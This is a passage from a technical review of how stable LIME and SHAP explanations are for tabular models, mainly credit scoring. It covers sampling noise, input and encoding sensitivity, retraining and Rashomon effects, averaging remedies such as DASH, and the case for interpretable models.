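The guarantee is much weaker for images. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) prove convergence if the number of copies exceeds a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, while the default number of copies is 1,000. The bound is sufficient, but fewer copies may be enough. In a test on a handwritten digit, five runs of 1,000 copies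 came close to the values the theory predicted.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two scores from 0 to 100 for checking LIME in practice. Both compare every pair of runs on the same case.

- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If each run lists seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 71.
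- The Coefficients Stability Index uses a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient. It is the share of pairs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

They tested the indices on a gradient-boosted tree model (a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). The data were 56,311 loan applications from Italian financial institutions, with 20 features each. They ran LIME ten times on an applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. With well-chosen settings, the runs agreed, and the main reasons were the credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With a poorly chosen kernel width and penalty on large coefficients, the runs gave completely different explanations of the same applicant. The check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

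Two runs that each picked seven of the 20 features at random would share 2.45 on average, so chance alone would give a score of about 35 on the first index. The second index can be high just because the runs are noisy, since noisy runs have wide intervals, which overlap easily.

KernelSHAP has up to two random draws. It samples sets of features to try, and the user often samples the baseline data, known as the background. The first draw adds little noise when there are few features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran KernelSHAP on a model with 12 features, using 1,500 of the 4,096 possible sets. Feature rankings from different runs had a median correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order. LIME, with 5,000 altered copies of the input, reached 0.944. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 across KernelSHAP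 reruns, against 0.145 across different models. On two data sets in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP returned almost identical attributions every time.

Redrawing the background can have a much larger effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP with five random backgrounds of 100 rows, a size that the official SHAP tutorials often use. In one example, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. This data set had 16 features, too many for KernelSHAP to try every set of features, so the runs may also have differed because they sampled different sets. The other three data sets had at most ten features, few enough to try every set, so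 the background accounts for the differences between KernelSHAP runs on those data sets.

The linear credit score from the first section helps explain the size of the effect. It subtracted 2 points for every £1,000 of income below the average, which gave an applicant −16 points for income. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £15,000. The average of 100 random rows has a standard error of £1,500, which gives the attribution a standard error of 3 points. If debt contributed −14 points, the two features would often swap places in the ranking from one run to the next. With 1,000 rows, the attribution's standard error falls to just under 1 point.

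Most readers look at the leading feature, which can differ between two explanations even when the attribution values hardly change. Hwang and colleagues therefore warn against judging stability by the distance between two sets of attributions.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar cases should get similar explanations. They measure this by the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input near a case x:

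L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, the bars denote straight-line distance, and x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance ε of x. The measure is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is bounded.

For the earlier model f = x₁ × x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value of each feature is x₁x₂/2. The explanation is (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) and (0.605, 0.605) at (1.1, 1.1). The explanation moves by 0.148 and the input by 0.141, a ratio of 1.05. This is the highest ratio possible from (1, 1) if each feature can change by at most 0.1. If another method's explanation went from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1) when x₂ moved by 0.01, its ratio would be 40. No particular value counts as acceptable, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

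They first applied it to LIME and SHAP explanations of random forests on standard tabular datasets. A search program looked for the nearby input that changed each explanation most. For one house-price prediction, it found an almost identical input with a considerably different explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then compared seven methods on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Adding slight noise to a digit barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations, sometimes dramatically. The noise affected all the methods, and LIME did worst. They conclude that perturbation-based methods, which query the model on altered inputs, are more prone to instability than gradient-based methods. Gradient methods could still fail badly. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient map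 looked remarkably different.

The search could try 200 inputs for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower, so it may have missed their worst cases. The comparison could also overstate their sensitivity to input changes, because their explanations vary between runs and the paper reports no reruns on unchanged inputs. If rerunning alone moves an explanation by 0.05, dividing by an input change of 0.01 gives a ratio of 5 even if the input change had no effect. Sampling noise can't be the whole cause, because occlusion uses no random sampling and its explanations of the digits also changed dramatically.

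Later results depend on the stability measure. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods for explaining logistic regression and naive Bayes models. SHAP was the most stable by the Lipschitz measure, but LPI was the most stable by measures that consider only the top five features.

The standard version of LIME for tables has another cause of instability, which Garreau and von Luxburg suggest may have caused some of the 2018 results. Apart from sampling noise, it gives the same explanation to any two cases in the same bins, but it can give very different explanations to two cases on either side of a bin's edge. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the feature's weight in the model multiplied by the amount by which the feature's average value in the applicant's bin exceeds its average over the other bins.

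Suppose the model is f(x) = x, with x spread evenly from −10 to 10. The four bins then have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A case at 0.01 gets a coefficient of 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33, and a case at −0.01 gets −3.33. The coefficient changes sign even though the two cases differ by only 0.02 in both input and output.

### Where the model itself changes sharply

The main objection to these tests is that a faithful explanation must change where the model's output changes. If a lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, applicants earning £19,900 and £20,100 should get different explanations. A method that gave both the same explanation would score well on stability but be wrong about at least one applicant.

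The experiments partly support this. On a simple two-feature data set, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a neural network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between nearby cases, its exact SHAP values change by at most 2√d × L, where d is the number of features. With 16 features, the limit is 8L. The theorem also covers models that stay within L for most nearby pairs, and their SHAP values then mostly stay within the corresponding limit. A smooth model's SHAP values therefore can't change greatly between nearby cases unless estimation noise adds to the change.

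The reasons for a prediction can change even when the prediction doesn't, so looking only at cases where the prediction stays the same, as with the bull mastiff, doesn't solve the problem. The model f₂ in the previous section rises with a slope of 3 until z = 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −1. Between z = 0.49 and z = 0.51, its output goes from 1.47 to 1.49, while its gradient, which is correct at both points, goes from 3 to −1.

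Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer tracing a fault may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being predicted needs influences that persist across similar cases, so they may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

Averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with continuous noise change by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where M is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a larger region, so a refusal threshold at £20,000 would appear as a gentle slope.

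If an explanation changes between nearby cases, that is therefore weak evidence of error until someone has checked how the model behaves there. This objection does not apply to differences between reruns, or to the reversal at LIME's bin edge, where the model was linear.

### How a feature is encoded

Developers often group ages into bands or turn a category into several yes-or-no columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of one person in US census data whose income a model predicted. Age was the most important feature when it was given in years. When they grouped ages into 12 equal bands and gave everyone in a band the band's median age, age fell to fifth place, although the model and the SHAP software were the same. They warn that a lender worried about a discrimination claim could look for a grouping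 that makes age seem unimportant.

If a medical model has separate yes-or-no columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker", SHAP may split the credit for one fact between them, or give it all to one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues therefore add the attributions of all columns that come from the same feature.

Patel's study compares SHAP and LIME when people's ages are grouped into bands. The model is a random forest, trained on 1994 census data, that predicts whether an American earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its band, and explained the same 120 predictions with KernelSHAP and LIME under six groupings. These used three, five or ten bands, which covered either equal ranges of age or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have grouped the ages in every condition.

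The study's most useful feature is its noise floor, the change that rerunning an explanation produces when nothing else differs. Between reruns, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by a median of 0.0003 in predicted probability. LIME's coefficients are in different units, so Patel compared the two methods' changes as shares of the total attribution. On that measure, LIME was about five times noisier. The table gives the median change under each grouping as a multiple of the same method's noise floor. The last column counts people whose SHAP attribution for age changed more than it did in 95% of reruns while their predicted class stayed the same.

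| Age bands | Predicted class changed | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal range | 5.8% | 59 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 5, equal range | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 10, equal range | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17 | 1.15 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% |

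The predicted class changed for between one and seven of the 120 people. The forest's accuracy, measured by how well it ranks high earners above low earners, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. A developer who checked only the predictions would have seen almost no difference, but in five of the six groupings, most people's SHAP attributions changed a lot while their predicted class stayed the same.

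"Large" here is relative to KernelSHAP's noise, which is tiny. With ten equally populated bands, the median change was 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability, which no applicant would care about. With three bands of equal width, it was 0.0215, about two percentage points, which might matter to someone asking how much their age counted.

LIME's changes exceeded its noise floor only with three bands. But its noise floor is higher than SHAP's and can hide changes that would stand out in SHAP, so this result doesn't make LIME the safer choice. The grouping may still have had an effect where the ratio was below 1, because Patel compared the original and grouped ages using the same random draws, whereas the noise floor is measured across different draws.

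The rankings hardly changed overall. The median correlation between the original order of features and the new one was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap between the old and new top three features was 100% under every grouping. With three bands of equal range, however, age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME. A fall from first to fifth place, as in the 2025 example, can therefore happen, but Patel's results give no reason to think it is typical. They also don't show that it is rare, because they cover only one feature, one data set and one type of model.

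Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, grouping the ages is the same as explaining the original model for a person of a different age, against a background of people whose ages have changed too. With three bands of equal range, everyone under about 41 is assigned the age 29. A 19-year-old then gets a 29-year-old's explanation, which may be perfectly faithful for a 29-year-old. This is another form of the sharp-model objection, and Patel accepts that experiments on a frozen model can't separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of the changed input. The changes in SHAP's attributions partly followed the changes in the model's predicted probabilities, with a correlation across people of between 0.42 and 0.76, depending on the grouping.

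### The user's settings

Changing LIME's kernel width can remove a feature from an explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. At a width of 1, the coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ is zero, while that of x₁ stays well away from zero.

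The standard version doesn't have this fault for linear models, because its coefficients don't depend on the width. They do for other models, and when Garreau and von Luxburg explained a nonlinear model of wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They advise using a large width and consider the default satisfactory. But at a very large width, every altered copy has equal weight. The coefficient then compares the model's average output for cases in the applicant's bin with its average over all the copies, so the explanation is steadier but much less local.

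The number of bins affects the explanation even when the model is linear. In the example of f(x) = x, using five bins instead of four would give bin averages of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. A case near zero would then fall in the middle bin, and because the other bins also average zero, its coefficient would drop from 3.33 to 0. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

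The main setting in SHAP is the baseline, and choosing a different baseline means asking a different question, as the hand-worked example in the first section showed. But few LIME users who choose five bins instead of four mean to ask a different question.

### Remedies and what each one removes

Taking more samples reduces only the noise between reruns, and it can be slow. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 cases with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. They cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which going from 100 rows to 1,000 made SHAP more stable but required more computation.

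Deterministic methods give the same explanation on every run. TreeSHAP had a variance of 0.000 over ten runs in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, but it works only on tree-based models. Visani and colleagues describe a deterministic variant of LIME that replaces the random copies with real training cases close to the applicant. Its explanations may be poor where there are few such cases.

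SHAP users can also summarise the training data as a few cluster centres and use those as the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but that the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data. Patel avoided the method because averaging category codes can produce a background person with no occupation. A newer technique, "compress then explain", which selects representative rows, reduced the differences in the attributions but left the rankings about as unstable as random sampling did. Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat one draw, which guarantees the same output each time but does not make it more accurate.

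Uncertainty intervals do not remove the variation, but they show how much of it comes from sampling. An applicant who sees −16 points for income and −14 for debt, each with a standard error of 3, can tell that the order may be due to sampling. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* found that five runs were generally enough to measure this noise for LIME and SHAP, apart from a mild distortion on one data set. The intervals cover only sampling noise, however. For the case at 0.01, LIME could report a coefficient of 3.33 with a very narrow interval, and nothing in that result would show that the sign reverses at −0.01.

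Reducing input sensitivity requires a different remedy, such as the wider averaging described above, which loses local detail. *OptiLIME* (2020) proposes choosing the kernel width that gives the highest stability while still allowing a relevant local fit, using the two indices from Visani and colleagues. This replaces an arbitrary choice with a rule, but the explanation still depends on the width selected. A good fit also does not guarantee stability. In Patel's study, the median fit of LIME's linear model stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even under the grouping that changed the age attribution most.

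None of these remedies removes the effect of encoding. Patel recommends recording the preprocessing with each explanation, so that a reader who sees a number for "age" can tell whether the model received an age in years or the midpoint of a band.

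## What happens to explanations when the model is retrained

Training a model usually involves chance. Gradient boosting often trains each tree on a random sample of the rows, and a neural network starts from random weights. A lender that retrains on the same data with a new random seed can therefore get an equally accurate model that relies on different features. Even exact explanations of the two models could then give different reasons for refusing the same applicant.

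*The Attribution Impossibility* (Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, May 2026) describes a credit model that uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. In its hypothetical example, the model is retrained 20 times, and SHAP ranks income as the top driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half, so the main reason given for a refusal depends on the random seed. In the paper's simulated credit data, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, 8% of the retrained models reversed their usual order.

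### Equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of different models that fit the same data about equally well. In symbols, it contains every model f of a given type for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where L is the model's average error, f* is the best model and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. Definitions differ over which data to measure the error on. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses the training data, while *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also gives a version based on separate validation data.

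Correlated features enlarge the set of models that predict almost equally well. Suppose the best prediction of default risk is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ measures how low an applicant's income is and x₂ how high the debt ratio is, both scaled to a variance of 1. One model uses the weights 1.5 and 0.5, and another uses 0.5 and 1.5. Each adds 0.5 × (1 − ρ) to the mean squared error, where ρ is the correlation between the features. With no correlation, the extra error is a quarter of the variance in x₁ + x₂, which is easy to notice. At ρ = 0.95, it is less than 1% of that variance. Both models then predict almost as well as the best one, although one gives income three times the weight of the debt ratio and the other does the reverse.

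*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared ten models with nearly identical accuracy on the same data. One feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Müller, Toborek and colleagues studied several data sets and attribution methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). They found that the amount of disagreement also depends on how researchers tune the models and which measure they use to compare explanations.

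### Why no ranking can do everything

*The Attribution Impossibility* considers rankings of features by importance and defines three properties.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order.

"Complete" here means "ranks all features". It has nothing to do with completeness as defined earlier, which is about what the attributions sum to.

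The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if two features satisfy the Rashomon property. Income and the debt ratio satisfy it if one model gives income the larger attribution and another model gives the debt ratio the larger attribution.

To prove this, suppose that some ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features first, say income. Because it is stable, it also places income first for the model that gives the debt ratio the larger attribution. But a ranking faithful to that model must place the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking places the debt ratio first.

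Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the Rashomon property, so the main practical question is when that property holds. They show that it holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Swapping the features in any model then gives an equally good model with the attributions swapped, and each order of the attributions is equally likely.

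Real features are rarely interchangeable, and the theorem counts a ranking as unstable even if only one model in a million reverses it. The flip rate, which is the share of retrained models that reverse the usual order of two features, is more useful. It is approximately Φ(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the average gap between the two features' importance, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flip rate is 50% when the average gap is zero, 16% when it is one standard deviation, and 2% when it is two.

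Correlation alone is not enough to make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In a data set on breast tumours, two measures of the size of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of 50 models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped in 2%. In LendingClub data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

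A lender could fix the seed or switch off random sampling. With sampling off, 50 models trained with different seeds gave identical rankings. But the rankings became unstable again when Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows. In that test, 45 pairs had flip rates above 10%, compared with 67 when only the random sampling within XGBoost varied. A lender that retrains on new loans would face the same instability.

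Conditional SHAP, which accounts for correlations between features, can reduce how much attributions change after retraining, but the top-ranked feature can still change. Suppose the original model outputs x₁ and the retrained model outputs x₂, both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an applicant with both features at 1, marginal SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1 and 0 under the original model, and 0 and 1 under the retrained model. Conditional SHAP gives 0.55 and 0.45 under the original model, and 0.45 and 0.55 under the retrained model.

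### How common the problem is

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public data sets. They examined every pair of features with a positive or negative correlation stronger than 0.5, and classed a data set as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, which means at least three of the 20 models. They found that 52 data sets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

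A data set needs only one unstable pair of features to count as unstable, and a data set with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The two features that change places might rank 60th and 61st, where no applicant would see them. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls the 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models detect a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But false positives are also possible. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a data set with a hundred such pairs would very probably count as unstable. The survey shows that correlated features often change places, but not how often the top reason changes.

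The settings mattered moderately. Of the eight data sets tested with three configurations of tree depth, number of trees and learning rate, four to six were classed as unstable, depending on the configuration. The type of model mattered more. On the breast tumour data, 87% of feature pairs had flip rates above 10% for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Rerunning KernelSHAP on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable, so noise in KernelSHAP could not explain most of the neural networks' instability.

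For single decisions, the main source of instability depends on the size of the data set. In addition to the repeated SHAP runs described in the previous section, Hwang and colleagues retrained their models with the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small data sets, with 988 loans and 392 diabetes records, retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background sample did. Redrawing had the greater effect on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. Retraining is therefore the first concern for a lender with few records, while a lender with many may gain more from a larger background sample.

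### How gradient boosting favours one feature

In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trace part of the instability to the order in which boosting builds its trees. Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so if the first tree happens to split on income, it removes much of the signal that income shares with the debt ratio. The debt ratio then has less to add, and later trees tend to split on income again. With another seed, the first tree might split on the debt ratio instead, giving it the same advantage.

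*The Attribution Impossibility* estimates the size of this advantage. Once the model has used income, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the debt ratio's variance is new information. Suppose later trees choose between income and the debt ratio in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ², and each feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. Income's attribution is then 1/(1 − ρ²) times the debt ratio's. At ρ = 0.9, income would get about 84 of every 100 splits and the debt ratio 16, a ratio of about 5.3.

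The ratio in trained models was much smaller than predicted. A tree with one split divides applicants into only two groups, such as high and low income, which captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² with (2/π)ρ² lowers the prediction at ρ = 0.9 to 2.1. The table compares both predictions with the ratios of split counts in XGBoost models trained on simulated data.

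| Correlation ρ | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Corrected for one split | Measured, one-split trees | Measured, trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

The correction works fairly well for one-split trees at high correlations but fails for deeper trees, whose ratios barely depend on the correlation. At depth 3, the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 throughout. Attributions are also only roughly proportional to split counts, so the formula gives an order of magnitude at best.

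Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so early choices don't influence later ones, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### From global rankings to single decisions

The theorem and the survey concern global importance, such as mean absolute SHAP. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that local attributions are on average at least as unstable. If φ(f, x) is the size of income's attribution for applicant x under model f, then

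variance over f of [average over x of φ(f, x)] ≤ average over x of [variance over f of φ(f, x)].

The inequality holds because changes for different applicants can cancel. Suppose one model attributes 10 points to income for the first applicant and 6 for the second, and a retrained model attributes 6 and 10. Income's global importance, the average of the two, is 8 in both models, although each applicant's attribution has moved by 4 points.

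The paper extends this argument from the variance of attributions to the flip rate of rankings, but the extension assumes that the gap between two features is the same for each applicant as for the population, which is often false. Suppose income contributes 20 points and the debt ratio 5 for one applicant, and the figures are reversed for another. The two features have equal global importance, so a change of one point can reverse the global ranking without changing either applicant's main reason. A lender has to compare an applicant's attributions across retrained models to find out whether that applicant's reasons are stable. When Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads did this in a simulation of loan refusals, 43% of refused applicants had a top reason that depended on which of 25 models was used.

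### Averaging over retrained models

A proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently and averages their SHAP values. If the seed determines whether income or the debt ratio gets most of the credit, averaging over many seeds will divide it more evenly.

A test shows whether the averaged ranking of two features is reliable. For each of M models, the user subtracts one feature's importance from the other's. With D as the average of these differences and s as their standard deviation, the test statistic is

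Z = |D| / (s/√M).

Suppose income scores 3, −1, 2, −2 and 3 points above the debt ratio in five models. The average difference is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so Z is 0.95. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the method reports a tie.

The same quantities show how many models the lender would need to separate the features. For the averaged ranking to have the wrong order no more than 5% of the time, the number of models must be at least

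M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

In the example, the formula gives 2.71 × 5.5/1², or about 15 models, although five models give only a rough estimate of σ and Δ. For the two measures of nucleus size in the tumour data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. If the features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough.

For the tumour pair, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads reported that the flip rate fell from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 models. They also reported a rate of zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test, so there was no second average to compare with the first. Their formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% at that size.

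With five models, the standard correction for small samples raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.78. A high Z shows that the average has a settled order, but single models can still reverse it. With 25 models and Z = 1.96, the gap is 0.39 standard deviations, and about 35% of single models would reverse the pair. The paper's guideline that pairs above the threshold flip at most about 2.5% of the time contradicts its own formula.

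Keeping the explanation stable means that some features share a rank. A lender would say that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors, without saying which mattered more. With five tied features, the explanation doesn't choose among the 120 possible orders. According to the paper, any such choice would be arbitrary, which is correct if the features are interchangeable. A low Z doesn't prove that they are, since more models might separate them, as the formula predicts for the tumour pair.

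Averaging explanations requires independently trained models, and boosting a single model for longer is not a substitute. *First-Mover Bias* tested this on data about superconducting materials by repeating each method 50 times and measuring the average rank correlation between runs. Averaging across models that differed only in their seeds scored 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the usual workflow of tuning 30 models and explaining the best one, and 0.72 for a single model with about 15,000 trees.

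The full DASH procedure trains 200 models with varied settings and discards the less accurate ones. It then averages up to 30 of the rest, selected because they use the features in different ways. On the tumour data it scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.38 for the usual workflow. On the superconductors, averaging the most accurate models scored 0.98 and DASH 0.96, so selecting for diversity doesn't always help. DASH took about 3.2 times as long as the usual workflow.

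### The model that made the decision

A refused applicant could object to an explanation averaged over several models, because only the deployed model made the decision. If that model uses income and ignores the debt ratio, a faithful explanation assigns the debt ratio no importance. The averaged explanation would assign it some, and an applicant who paid off debts as a result would be no more likely to be approved by the deployed model.

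Attributions averaged over retrained models can explain a different decision from the one the deployed model made, because they sum to the average model's output minus its baseline. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 50%. If the deployed model predicts 62% for an applicant and the retrained models average 48%, the lender refuses the applicant, but the averaged attributions explain a prediction that would have led to approval.

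Caraker and colleagues accept that a single model's uneven attribution is legitimate. They recommend leaving the deployed model unchanged, using DASH offline as an audit, and recording both rankings. The law may require the lender to state its reasons for a refusal, and this approach answers the objection only if the lender doesn't present the averages as those reasons.

The audit can still matter to the applicant. Someone refused for low income may spend a year raising it, then face a retrained model that relies mainly on the debt ratio. A lender could use the deployed model's attributions to explain the refusal and, if the attributions vary widely across retrained models, warn the applicant that the same reason may not apply next time.

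### Using a model that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using any post-hoc explanations when decisions seriously affect people's lives. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations starts with their fidelity to the model. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the same function, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

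An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

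The fidelity argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual describes only one change that would have reversed the decision. That description can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Exact SHAP values also answer a narrow question correctly.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. For tabular data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. A machine-learning program found three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

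In another of Rudin's projects, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. These corrections improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the conclusion that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

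One objection is that simple models are less accurate on some tasks. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that some high-stakes applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered one. Her examples mostly use tables whose columns already mean something to a person, so they give less guidance for X-rays or text, where a model has to find useful patterns among pixels or words. For loan applications, a lender can train both a simple model and a black box and compare them on held-out cases. If the simple model does as well, accuracy is not a reason to prefer the black box.

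A simple model is also only one of many that could fit the data about equally well. A lasso model is easy to read, but retraining it on a slightly different sample can make it drop income and keep the debt ratio instead. Ordinary linear regression has a milder version of this problem. When two features have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the difference between their estimated weights is 20 times what it would be with no correlation. An applicant refused under a rule about income can check exactly how the rule applied, but an equally accurate rule about the debt ratio might have approved the loan.

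An interpretable model therefore lets the lender see what the deployed model computed, but doesn't show that the data required that model. If two short rule lists predict default equally well, the lender can compare them openly, choose the one based on features that applicants can change, and explain why. A large Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, may help Rudin's case for interpretable models, because the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

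## Tests in which the right answer is known or can be measured

There is no agreed correct explanation of a real black-box model to check an explanation tool against, because any explanation depends on the baseline and on which changes to the input matter. Some researchers instead generate artificial data from their own formula, so they know which features drive the outcome, but a model trained on that data may work differently from the formula. Others take a real model, change the input features that a tool names as important, and measure how much the output changes. This tests the model itself, but the result depends on how the researchers change the features.

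### Artificial data with known drivers

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank of England's model review division, tested four popular methods on artificial data. They published the test, *Explainability in machine learning*, in June 2026 on the Bank's staff blog, which carries its authors' views and not necessarily the Bank's.

Cickovic and Serafino generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The features were independent in one data set and correlated in the other. In the correlated set, the median absolute correlation between features was about 0.20, and a smaller number of pairs were more strongly correlated. They consider this pattern typical of credit-risk data.

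On each data set, they trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, then applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each model. For the top ten features, they compared the resulting rankings with the ranking by the true coefficients. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole experiment 500 times.

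With independent features, every method recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median ρ typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, the results varied much more between runs, and some runs had a negative ρ. In many runs, one of the three features with the strongest true effects fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten. Features with little or no true effect often ranked high.

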